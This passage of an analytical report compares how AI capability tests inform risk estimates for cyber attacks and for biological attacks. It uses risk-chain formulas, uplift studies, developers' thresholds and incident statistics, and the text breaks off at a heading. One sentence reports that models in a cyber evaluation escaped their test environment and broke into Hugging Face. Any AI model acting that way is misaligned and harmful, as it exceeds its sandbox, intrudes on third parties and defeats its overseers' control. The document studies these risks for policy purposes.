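# Why capability evidence carries different weight for AI cyber risk than for AI biological risk

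## From a capability test to a risk estimate

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous skills, usually before release and sometimes again afterwards. The leading developers' tests cover hacking and biological weapons, among other fields. A model might break into computer systems by itself or help a criminal do so, and it might help someone produce a dangerous organism and use it against people. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or can help a person do, in a potentially harmful field like these. Developers and governments also use the results to judge how much danger the model adds to the world. An evaluation-anchored risk estimate is an estimate of the probability or size of real harm that is based mainly on a test result, and it is a much stronger claim than the test result itself.

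### What the tests measure

The simplest evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score a model. Cybench, for instance, consists of 40 puzzles like those in hacking competitions, and a model's score is the share it solves. A cyber range is more demanding because the model has to work its way through a simulated computer network. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes one such range, a corporate network with a 32-step attack, as the best public stand-in for the kind of hacking ability that developers worry about. In biology, many tests consist of written questions. Researchers also run trials in which volunteers either write a plan or carry out procedures in a wet lab (a laboratory where people physically handle biological materials).

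Developers run many of these tests on their own models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and independent evaluators such as the non-profit METR also test models. Outsiders often cannot check a developer's result because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, companies tend to rely on private in-house tests.

Safety engineers define a hazard as a source of danger, a harm as the damage that occurs, and a risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) treats capability scores as evidence of hazard, which makes them an input to a risk calculation and not its result. Even if a model solves every task in Cybench, harm follows only if somebody wants to use it for an attack and gets access to it, the target has a weakness the model can exploit, and the defenders fail.

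### The risk chain

The usual way to join these conditions together is to multiply them:

expected harm per year = N × a × p × H

N is the number of threat actors (people, groups or states that might carry out an attack of a given type), a is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm that one success causes. Some authors merge N and a. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), for example, divides the expected harm of catastrophic terrorism into attempt rate, success rate and severity.

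| Term | Cyber example | Biological example |
|---|---|---|
| N, actors | About 10 ransomware groups of one particular type | People or groups who set out to cause an outbreak |
| a, attempts per actor per year | About 200 break-in attempts | Possibly one attempt in several years, so a number below 1 |
| p, probability of success | About 10% | The chance of getting from a first plan to people falling ill |
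| H, harm per success | Ransom, repairs and lost business, in dollars | Deaths and illnesses |

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cyber figures for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. Its example is a gang of about ten people that breaks into small and medium-sized firms, steals their files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. Ten such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year with a 10% success rate, would carry out 200 successful attacks a year. If about 30% of the victims pay, and the average payment is near the $100,000 that such gangs hope for, ransoms come to about $6 million. The full H is larger because victims also pay for repairs and lose business.

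To reach ten gangs, Murray and colleagues started from roughly 700 criminal groups and individuals who use ransomware supplied by larger operators. They assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of the right size, then narrowed these to 80 that target smaller firms, 32 that both steal and encrypt data, and finally the 29% or so of those that get in through a software flaw. Their plausible range is 1 to 40 gangs. They estimated attempts per gang in three ways, getting 150 from staff time, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from the income a gang needs to keep going, and settled on 200. The calculations that gave 350 and 400 already assume the 10% success rate, so a and p are less independent than they appear in the formula.

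The term p is itself a product, because an attack has stages and has to get through all of them:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each pᵢ is the chance of passing stage i for an attacker who has passed all the earlier ones. In the ransomware example, gaining a first foothold succeeds 60% of the time, running the attacker's code 50% and obtaining administrator rights 70%, so 21% of attempts pass all three stages. A single stage with a 1% chance caps the overall chance of success at 1%, however likely the attacker is to pass the others. If an attacker can try two independent routes through a stage and needs only one to work, the chance of passing that stage is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the routes' chances of success. Two routes with a 50% chance each give a 75% chance of passing.

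Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological attacks, measuring H in casualties. To put both kinds of harm on one scale, they use a California law, SB-53, which treats an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. But they do not estimate N or H for biological attacks.

### Base rates and uplift

A base rate is how often a given kind of attack happens, before counting any change due to AI. It depends heavily on what counts as an attack. Murray and colleagues came across an estimate of 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022. With some 3,000 people working in ransomware, that would be about 160,000 attempts per person, presumably because the estimate includes every automated scan or email. Murray and colleagues counted only cases in which a gang launches an attack on a particular vulnerable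 device, and they found no published statistics on how often that happens.

Where attacks are rare, the record of past attacks mostly limits how high the risk could be. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets such a limit. If the chance of an attack were 6% every year, 50 years would pass without one less than one time in twenty, so a quiet stretch that long makes a 6% rate hard to believe. Annual rates of 1% and 0.001% both remain possible, and they differ by a factor of a thousand.

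Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with the tools they already had. It can occur at any link. In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues define "efficacy uplift" as the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it, and "volume uplift" as the same ratio for the total number of attempts, N × a. Uplifts multiply, so if AI doubles the attempts and raises p from 10% to 15%, expected harm triples.

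The answer also depends on what "already had" means. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares the model with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's biological threshold compares it with the tools of 2021. A developer may instead compare a new model with one already available, to find out what releasing the new one would add. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a trial, in which ten novices using the new model, Beam, and ten using an existing model, Kimi K3, tried to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Nine of the Beam group and eight of the Kimi group scored zero. The developer concluded that neither model gives novices material help. These scores fit that conclusion, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. It also had no group working without a model, so it could not measure what either model adds to ordinary tools.

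### Relative and absolute claims

Converting a relative claim, such as "the model doubles the risk", into an absolute one, such as "the chance of an attack is 1% a year", requires the base rate, which is the chance of an attack without the model. Suppose, for illustration, that a biological attack would kill a million people. If its chance without the model is 0.01% a year, doubling it adds 100 expected deaths a year. If its chance is 1%, doubling it adds 10,000. Even if an experiment proved the doubling, we would still need the base rate to choose between these estimates.

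The same applies to financial losses. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that interval, a 10% increase would add between $10 billion and $100 billion a year.

Regulators in older industries set absolute limits. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing less than once in a billion flight hours. They want AI developers to be able to make similar claims, such as 90% confidence that a model with a given benchmark score would raise expected annual damage above $1 billion. Relative claims, such as those from human uplift studies, are easier to make. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these studies are most common for chemical,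 biological, radiological and nuclear threats, presumably because there are no reliable estimates of such rare events.

The relative claim also fails when the base rate is zero. The cyber report by Murray and colleagues gives the example of an amateur hacker who attacks the control systems of a uranium plant. If no amateur does this today, N and a are both zero and stay zero under any multiplier, so someone has to choose the new values directly.

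### Novices and experts

The same model gives different people different amounts of help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible. The rungs are money, skill, equipment and staff. A state starts near the top and an amateur near the bottom, and AI supplies some of the rungs each is missing.

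Help for novices mainly raises N, because more people become able to make a serious attempt, and their p, which starts low. Help for experts can raise a p that is already substantial, and it can raise H if it lets them build something worse than what exists. Developers' thresholds for biology reflect this division. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological or chemical threats, and its "Critical" level covers one that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic similarly distinguishes people with basic technical training from expert-backed teams.

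A small relative gain in capability for professionals can matter more than a large one for novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that states and comparable groups may get little relative uplift because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement may count for more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff and advanced laboratories. Lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting advice, and are still limited by their own skill. A trial with students therefore does not show how much a state programme would gain.

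### If-then rules

Developers mostly avoid the calculation. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model must have certain safeguards (measures that stop or limit harmful use, such as refusals, monitoring and restricted access). METR compared twelve published policies and found capability thresholds in nine of them. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra*, a statement of 1 September 2026, that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's account, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation requires stronger safeguards, and nobody first has to estimate how many additional intrusions (unauthorised entries into real systems) the model would cause, or what they would cost.

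These thresholds apply at different points in the risk chain. OpenAI's cyber levels describe what a model can do. Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is a measure of risk, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Google DeepMind's. Companies also change their frameworks. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework that contains its levels, a month after models in one of its own cyber evaluations had escaped their test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face.

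In December 2025 Murray and colleagues, a team led from the research organisation SaferAI, made two criticisms of if-then practice. Developers do not measure the risk itself, so they cannot know how much a safeguard lowers it or whether the safeguard is enough. And a standard test measures one ability in isolation, although real harm depends on how several abilities combine, what attackers choose to do, and the target. The paper on method adds that a claim that a model "significantly" raises risk is hard to refute, whereas a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage is clearly wrong if damage stays flat.

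The if-then rule is still useful because it needs no base rate and a company can apply it within days of a test. The alternative is not ready, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present. But a threshold still depends on a risk estimate. Whoever set it judged that a model above it adds enough danger to justify safeguards, and that judgement implies rough values for N, a, p and H, whether or not anyone wrote them down.

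### Two readings

A test result may support a risk estimate better for cyber attacks than for biological ones, because attacks on computers happen every day and a simulated network has a good deal in common with a real one. Anterola and colleagues come close to this view. They applied the same formula to both domains and got a dollar figure for cyber, with large uncertainty, and a list of missing evidence for biology.

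The other reading is that both estimates are weak for different reasons, and that the cyber figure looks firmer than it is. Anterola and colleagues adjusted their starting values for each type of attack to add up to the $500 billion total, and they left out any benefit that defenders get from AI. The biological estimate has other gaps, including the missing base rate and the practical laboratory work that a written test does not measure. If the first reading is right, a developer deciding on a release can rely more on a cyber score than on a biological one, but if the second is right, neither score is strong evidence alone, and each domain needs a different kind of additional evidence.

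## Theory: which links of each risk chain a test can measure

The usual argument for trusting cyber scores more than biological ones is that a test can reproduce more of the attack. A hacker breaks into computers using software that an AI model can also use, so testers can give the model a practice network and see how far it gets. Someone who wants to cause an outbreak also has to obtain materials, handle them skilfully and escape detection, and a good written answer does none of this. A test can therefore cover most of p, the probability that an attempt succeeds, for cyber attacks but only part of it for biological ones. In biology, the number of attempts per year, N × a, is also tiny and poorly known.

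Carter Musheno, the intern who wrote the CSIS primer, makes this argument. He calls the cyber environment "digitally native" and says developers train models heavily on code because it is easy to check whether code works. A model can therefore supply most of what a hacker needs. In biology, a model supplies information, but materials, laboratory access and practical skill have to come from elsewhere. Musheno cites an August 2026 study in which researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The researchers were experts with specially adapted models and a well-equipped laboratory, so he doubts that a novice could soon do anything similar, though he thinks a capable laboratory might gain a good deal.

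*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also takes context into account. Its risk tiers depend on what a model can do, who can get access to it, and how bad the consequences could be, so the same capability can fall into different tiers in different settings.

### What biological tests leave out

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and ask which of them existing tests reach.

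| Stage | Main barrier | Coverage by existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Information | Good, and leading models score near the maximum |
| Obtaining materials | Physical access, checks by suppliers | One developer's test, with unpublished methods |
| Modifying the organism | Tacit knowledge | Partial, mostly through written questions |
| Preparing it for use | Tacit knowledge | Little, and no agreed test |
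| Release | Physical and operational | No test specific to this stage |
| Avoiding detection | Institutions | None listed |

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The tests mostly cover the stages where information is the barrier, which are also the stages where a chatbot helps most.

Cyber ranges also have gaps. The 32-step range that Anterola and colleagues use starts every model at the same point inside the network, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker gets in. This gap probably matters less than the gaps in biology tests. In the ransomware example from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the attacker had a 60% chance of gaining a first foothold, so leaving that step out would overstate p by less than a factor of two. In biology the untested stages may be the hardest ones, and a missing factor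 could be 0.5 or 0.005.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that large gains at the information stages may hardly affect the real risk while the physical stages stay difficult. This is the bottleneck argument. For example, if a would-be attacker has a 10% chance of making a workable plan and a 1% chance of completing all the later steps, the overall chance is 0.1%. A model that made a workable plan certain would raise it only to 1%.

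They also give two reasons to rely on the bottleneck less than this suggests. An attacker may have several ways through a stage, such as different sources of materials, and three independent routes with a 5% chance each give about a 14% chance of passing it. The physical barriers are also changing. Researchers have connected AI agents to smart glasses and laboratory robots that assist with experiments as they happen, and Anterola and colleagues treat the protection that practical difficulty provides as temporary and in need of monitoring.

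Whether there is a single bottleneck is disputed. For *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) interviewed biologists and security specialists for GovAI, a policy research organisation. Many of them described several imperfect layers of defence, none of which would stop every attempt alone. In their view, removing one layer raises the risk somewhat, and removing several multiplies it. If they are right, a test of only one layer still measures part of the risk, but it will not show whether a model weakens several layers at once.

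### A low base rate does not weaken the evidence

Doubling p doubles expected harm whatever the other factors are, because the risk chain is a product, so the rarity of biological attacks does not by itself make a capability score unimportant. The ten ransomware gangs of the earlier example make 2,000 attempts a year, and raising p from 10% to 20% takes them from 200 successes to 400. If one person in a century attempted a biological attack with a 1% chance of success, raising that chance to 2% would take the expected number of successes from one in 10,000 years to one in 5,000. In both domains, the elasticity of expected harm with respect to p is 1, meaning that a 1% rise in p raises expected harm by 1%. The absolute increase depends on the base rate, but it depends equally on H, which could be enormous for an epidemic.

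The same reasoning weakens the bottleneck argument. In the example above, help with planning left the attacker with only a 1% chance but multiplied expected harm by ten. A hard later stage limits how high p can go, but it doesn't reduce the proportional gain from help with an earlier stage. That gain depends on how hard the earlier stage was without help. If 80% of would-be attackers can already make a workable plan from books and the internet, perfect advice multiplies p by at most 1.25. So if the information was already easy to find, that is a better reason to discount a high score on written biology questions than the difficulty of later stages.

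The tenfold gain assumes that the chance of completing the later stages stays at 1%, which is doubtful. People who get through planning only because an AI model helped them are probably less able than people who managed alone, so a smaller share of them would succeed in a laboratory. Righetti similarly reasons that anyone who succeeds at the laboratory work is unusually capable or determined, so he raises his estimate of their chance at the practical steps that follow. An AI model that helped everyone through the laboratory work would weaken this selection effect.

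Trials also usually report gains in percentage points, while the product depends on ratios. One of Righetti's warning thresholds is a randomised trial in which AI enables an extra 10 percentage points of science and engineering graduates to complete a demanding laboratory task. He estimates that about 1% of such graduates could do this unaided, with a plausible range from 0.1% to 4%. A 10-point gain would multiply the success rate by 11 if the baseline were 1%, by 101 if it were 0.1% and by 3.5 if it were 4%, but the success rate with AI would be between 10% and 14% in all three cases. A trial like this therefore gives a fairly good estimate of p in the laboratory for someone with the model, but a poor estimate of how much the model multiplied it.

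### Where the difference comes from

If rarity isn't the reason, the difference has to come from how well a score predicts p, how uncertain the other factors are, and whether anyone can check the resulting estimate against events.

Besides missing some stages, a biological score predicts p poorly because success depends on how long people keep trying. In a survey that Righetti uses, the median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months of work, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Righetti also estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required period doubles. From these figures, he finds that 63% of the expected successes come from the few who persist for a year or more. Overall success would not rise much unless a model sped up the people who would otherwise quit after three to six months, and a trial with volunteers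 does not show when a real attacker would quit. A failed hacking attempt often sets the attacker back much less. An attacker with a 10% chance per attempt has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts.

The effect of the other factors is easiest to see with numbers. The ones below are invented. Assume that N × a, p and H are independent and that each follows a lognormal distribution, which means that an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. A standard deviation in log10 units describes the width. At 0.4, for example, the middle 90% of the distribution runs from about 4.5 times below the central estimate to 4.5 times above it. The standard deviation of the whole product is

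σ = √(σ²(N × a) + σ²(p) + σ²(H))

and the top of its 90% range is 10^(3.29σ) times the bottom. Now suppose that a capability test halves the uncertainty about p.

| | N × a | p | H | Whole product | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, before the test | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.47 | about 36-fold |
| Cyber, after the test | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.32 | about 11-fold |
| Biology, before the test | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.75 | about 300-fold |
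| Biology, after the test | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 | about 160-fold |

Although the test is equally good in both domains here, it leaves a far wider range in biology. Even a perfect test that removed all doubt about p would leave a range of about 130-fold in biology and 7-fold in cyber. Realistically, the biological test would also be worse. If it reduced the uncertainty about p only from 0.4 to 0.3, the range in biology would narrow from 300-fold to about 210-fold.

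A wide uncertainty range is not reassuring, because high values in a lognormal distribution pull the mean above the central estimate, and the gap grows with the uncertainty. Before the test, the mean is about 1.8 times the central estimate in the cyber example and about 4.5 times in the biological one.

The paper behind the ransomware example includes an analysis that weakens the cyber half of the example, calculating how far the estimate of total risk shifts when one factor at a time is fixed. Across nine cyber scenarios, the number of actors, attempts per actor, probability of success and damage all contributed similar amounts of uncertainty, whereas p accounts for 72% of the variance in the invented example. If the four factors shared the same total equally, halving the uncertainty of p would narrow the cyber range only from 36-fold to about 25-fold. That range would still be narrower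 than the biological one, but most of the benefit of a good cyber test would be gone. The paper's estimates also became more uncertain under the assumption of more capable AI, which is evidence against expecting cyber risk estimates to stay firm as models improve.

Researchers also disagree about how uncertain the biological factors are. Anterola and colleagues consider them unobservable because relevant attacks are very rare, nobody has observed one from start to finish, and casualty numbers are hypothetical. They consider the difference from cyber one of kind, not degree. Righetti is less pessimistic about some factors, rating the evidence as high for the number of people with enough education and money and for deaths in an epidemic, where natural pandemics provide data. He rates it as low for laboratory success, how many people would try, and whether a release would grow into an epidemic.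 Better trials could improve the estimate of laboratory success, but no test of a model can show how many people would try. He suggests that security agencies may hold private data on that.

Checking matters because a wrong estimate persists until evidence contradicts it. If AI doubled the successes of the ten ransomware gangs from 200 a year to 400, an organisation that counted them properly would notice within months, although it might struggle to prove that AI was the cause. If AI raised the annual chance of a biological attack from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of ten years without an attack would fall only from 99% to 90%, so a decade without one would hardly help distinguish the two rates. It would take about 300 years without an attack to make the 1% rate look unlikely by the usual one-in-twenty standard. In practice, the biological estimate can only be compared with other people's estimates.

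### Few able or few willing

The argument so far gives more weight to cyber capability evidence, but it leaves out why biological attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry one out and only one of them has the skill, or that two people want to and one has the skill. Either way there is one capable attacker, so the base rate is the same. If AI gave everyone the skill, there would be 1,000 capable attackers in the first case and two in the second. Neither the record of past attacks nor a test of the model can show which case we are in. If it is the first, a biological capability score could matter more than any cyber score.

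David Manheim, who founded a group that studies long-term risks, told the AI news site Transformer for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University made a similar point about experts. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, and attacks remain extremely rare, so having the skill doesn't seem to make people want to attack. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries instead about people who are malicious but otherwise average. In an essay that the article quotes, he argues that AI would give these people the skill, and he thinks there could be many of them.

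The figure for doctorates is good evidence that few biologists want to attack anyone. It is much weaker evidence about Amodei's concern, since people who spend years training as scientists may differ from people who fantasise about mass murder, and, according to the article, people with the motive rarely have the expertise. A doctorate also doesn't guarantee the skill. Righetti estimates that about 20% (range 5% to 50%) of laboratory biologists with doctorates could carry out the work he considers.

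Righetti's estimates are closer to the "few able" side. He assumes that a laboratory biologist is about ten times as likely to try in a given year as a science graduate, and thirty times as likely as someone in the remaining group, but the other groups are far larger. If his rates also apply to people who lack the skill, they imply that two or three people a year worldwide would try, of whom fewer than 2% would be biologists with doctorates and fewer than 1% could complete the laboratory work. Removing the skill barrier entirely could then raise the number of capable attackers more than a hundredfold. These are guesses, and he rates the evidence for both the success rates and the rates of trying as low. Still, they show that someone can expect very few attempts and also think that most would fail for lack of skill.

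### Capability can change the number of attempts

The calculations so far held N × a fixed while p changed. People choose whether to attack partly by how likely they are to succeed, so this is too simple. Allowing for it, the elasticity becomes

elasticity of expected harm = 1 + e₁ + e₂

where e₁ is the percentage change in N × a that follows from a 1% rise in p, and e₂ is the same for H. If success becomes easier and more people try, e₁ is positive and a capability gain does more damage than the simple product implies.

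There is some reason to expect this in biology. Righetti reports that the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is technical difficulty, which also discourages people from trying. In his scenario with a capable AI assistant, science graduates' laboratory success rate rises elevenfold and the share who try doubles. Their successful attempts therefore rise 22-fold, which gives an elasticity of about 1.3. Across all groups, the number of people able to do the work rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The doubling in the share who try is his judgement, and a laboratory trial could not have measured it.

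In cyber, AI might change N × a more directly. A gang of ten can run only as many attacks as its members have time for. A model that works without supervision removes that limit, and the number of attempts then depends mainly on how much computing the gang can pay for. Anterola and colleagues treat extra attacks as a percentage of today's number, and they acknowledge that this could be too low if attacks become fully autonomous. Murray and colleagues allow for such changes by asking experts how a benchmark score would affect the number of actors and attempts, as well as p and the damage. Records of past attacks lose some of their value if attacks change in this way, so the narrow uncertainty for N × a in the invented cyber example applies only to attacks as they are now.

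### Why extra cyber capability may add little

Cyber criminals already have tools that work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, notes that highly skilled and well-resourced hackers may get less immediate value from AI models, although they could do the most harm. If attackers can already break in, something other than the ability to break in may limit the damage.

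Money-making is one candidate. The gang in the earlier example breaks into about 20 victims' systems a year. Suppose, for illustration, that its members have time to negotiate with 25 victims. Doubling p gives them 40 break-ins but only five more ransoms to pursue, so income rises by a quarter at most. The harm per break-in falls, which makes e₂ negative. Ransomware may work this way, but the argument rests on plausibility, and a model that can hack can probably also write to victims. Victims who never pay still have to repair their systems. Suitable targets might also run short, particularly when many gangs rely on the same software flaw and a patch closes it for all of them.

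Defenders also use the models. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the skill that finds a weakness for an attacker also lets the system's owner repair it first. Musheno cites a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. He also reports that after the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. A test against a fixed network cannot show the net effect of attackers and defenders both using the models. For the same test score, successful attacks could rise if criminals adopt the model first, or fall if software companies do. Even a quick patch protects only the customers who install it.

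Anterola and colleagues assume no defensive gains in their main estimate, then test that assumption. About 73% of the added harm in the estimate comes from phishing, email fraud and common malicious software, where they believe, but have not measured, that defenders' AI is most advanced. If defence cancelled half of this harm, the total would fall by a little over a third. If it cancelled all of it, 27% of the total would remain, which they consider enough to keep their main conclusion about public access to the most capable models. That 27% comes from more skilled attackers, for whom the Forum expects less immediate value from AI, so the two positions are in tension over the part of the estimate that matters most.

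In biology, defenders are less able to counter a new capability quickly. Musheno recommends AI-assisted disease surveillance, faster vaccine development and stronger checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The DNA order checks affect p, but surveillance and vaccines mostly reduce H after an outbreak has begun. The checks also depend on slow institutions; Musheno notes that the US government's revised framework for the checks, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later.

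## The historical record of cyber attacks and biological attacks

Testing a model can help estimate p, but estimates of N, a and H usually have to start from the record of past attacks. Investigators document tens of thousands of cyber attacks a year, though they disagree about what the attacks cost. Counts of biological attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups range from a few dozen to about a hundred over roughly half a century, and nearly all of these attacks were small.

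### Counting intrusions

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 security incidents from 145 countries between October 2024 and November 2025. An incident is any event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information. More than 22,000 of the incidents were breaches, in which someone unauthorised definitely obtained data. Nearly a hundred organisations supplied cases, including forensics firms, police forces and insurers. Ransomware featured in 48% of the breaches, or more than 10,500.

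Verizon's totals depend heavily on who supplies the cases. The trade magazine Security Management (2025) gave the previous year's figures as 22,052 incidents and 12,195 breaches, so breaches rose by about 80% from one edition to the next and incidents by about 40%. The share of incidents that were breaches jumped from 55% to 71%, which suggests that the mix of cases changed, so the 80% rise in breaches doesn't measure growth in hacking. The mix also varies by industry: breaches were 34% of incidents in finance and 96% in healthcare. Verizon warns that reporting rules and sample sizes differ between industries too. Its percentages are probably a better guide to change than its totals.

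The FBI counts only the complaints that victims of online crime file on the website of its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims filed 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion. Only 3,611 of the complaints concerned ransomware. Verizon's count includes the cases its contributors knew of, and the estimate that Murray and colleagues had to set aside was 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. These three counts of the same crime differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

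Even so, the data are good enough to check parts of a risk model. In the earlier ransomware example, Murray and colleagues assumed that about 30% of victims pay and that gangs hope for around $100,000. Verizon found that 31% paid and that the median payment was $139,875. The two sources may draw on some of the same industry data, which would weaken the support their agreement provides, but the comparison would still have revealed a badly wrong assumption.

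### What the attacks cost

The FBI attributes almost 85% of recorded 2025 cybercrime losses to fraud, including $8.6 billion from investment scams. Hacking tests have little bearing on most of these losses. The bureau's "cyber threats" category covers ransomware, data breaches, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and SIM swapping (taking over a victim's phone number). It accounts for 10,153 complaints, about 1% of the total, and $518 million, or 2.5% of the losses. Business email compromise, in which criminals write as an executive or supplier and often use a hacked account, would add $3.0 billion, and breaches of personal data another $1.3 billion. Between 2.5% and 23% of recorded losses therefore depend on hacking, depending on which of these categories are counted. AI may well make fraud worse, but a score on a hacking test such as Cybench is poor evidence of that, so total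 cybercrime losses are the wrong base rate to multiply by such a score.

The reported ransomware losses of $32.3 million, or about $9,000 per complaint, are far too low. The FBI calls the loss rate "artificially low". The total normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and outside repair services, some victims report no amount, and others go directly to an FBI field office. If 31% of the 3,611 victims had paid the median ransom Verizon reported, the payments alone would have totaled about $157 million, nearly five times the reported loss.

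Estimates by security companies are much higher. According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), IBM puts the average cost of a data breach at $6 million, up from $4.99 million a year earlier. People build global totals by methods much like multiplying that average by the 22,000 breaches in the Verizon collection, which would give $132 billion, over six times what the FBI recorded for all online crime. That calculation is unsound because the companies IBM studied may be nothing like the victims in Verizon's cases. The $500 billion that Anterola and colleagues used as their starting point is about 24 times the FBI's figure. Part of that gap is legitimate, since a global total should include other countries, repairs, lost business and unreported crimes. The size of those items is mostly guesswork, so H is poorly known even for common cyber attacks.

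### Amateurs, gangs and state services

Attackers differ widely in ability, so a single base rate for "cyber attacks" would mean little. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues sorted cyber operations into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). OC1 covers amateur attempts, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions, in practice state services. Murray and colleagues place one of their ransomware scenarios at OC3 and an attack that disrupts infrastructure at OC4.

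The record is best in the middle of this scale. Criminals who want a ransom have to make themselves known to the victim, whereas amateurs who fail leave little trace and spies try to leave none. The true numbers of amateurs and spies could therefore be well above the recorded ones. Money was a motive in 98% of the breaches that Verizon examined in finance and 87% of those in manufacturing. Espionage was a motive in 15% of the manufacturing breaches and 21% of those in education. Ransomware is also fairly concentrated. The ten variants that victims most often reported to the FBI in 2025 accounted for 57% of ransomware complaints, although the bureau also identified 63 new variants that year. There is real data for estimating how many gangs operate at OC3, but much less for OC5, where an attack could do the most harm.

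Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that the standard catalogues of hackers' methods are limited to past behaviour because analysts build them from attacks they have already seen. He proposes describing possible cyber and biological attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. The scheme is particularly useful for biology because the few past biological attackers had very different combinations of these attributes.

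### Counting biological attacks

*Going Viral*, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that only 38 of the more than 200,000 terrorist events in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019, or 0.02%, involved biological weapons. It also cites a specialist database called POICN, which had a higher count of 107 biological incidents by 2017, largely because it includes plots and failed attempts. A 2015 risk analysis, summarised in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, found 42 bioterrorism incidents and 24 "biocrimes", which had personal rather than political motives. START, the terrorism research consortium that maintains several of these databases, lists 593 events in its *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite*, but these cover all four kinds of weapon.

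| Source of the count | What it includes | Years | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Terrorism Database | Terrorist attacks with biological weapons | 1970–2019 | 38 |
| POICN | Biological plots, attempts and attacks | Up to 2017 | 107 |
| 2015 risk analysis | Bioterrorism | 1972–2014 | 42 |
| 2015 risk analysis | Biocrimes | 1990–2015 | 24 |
| START | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events | 1990–2024 | 593 |

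Motive is one reason the counts differ. A poisoning over a private grudge may use the same material as a terrorist attack, but START keeps cases with criminal motives in a separate database, as its *Foundational Datasets* explains. Hoaxes affect the counts even more. According to *Toxic Terror* (2016), the FBI recorded one anthrax hoax in 1997 and more than 150 in 1998. A count that included them would have risen sharply in a single year, even if no one had released anything. Estimates of the combined frequency of biocrime and bioterrorism range from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year.

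Counts of attacks by non-state groups also leave out attacks by governments. Righetti lists the Rhodesian government's programme of the 1970s, which killed hundreds of African nationalists with chemical and biological weapons. In the 2015 analysis, terrorists and criminals together caused six deaths. The anthrax letters of 2001 caused five of them and were the only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents that killed anybody.

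The attacks that did succeed were mostly crude. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon contaminated restaurant food to keep people from voting in a local election, and hundreds fell ill. Turner, Marinconz and Shimp (2025), in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, call it one of the largest bioterrorism incidents in American history and stress that a small group with limited resources carried it out. *Going Viral* reports only 11 incidents since 2012, all small, and no evidence that anyone has ever carried out a successful mass-casualty terrorist attack with a contagious agent. Small biological attacks therefore happen about once a year, but there are no recorded cases of the large attacks that AI developers mainly worry about.

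### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

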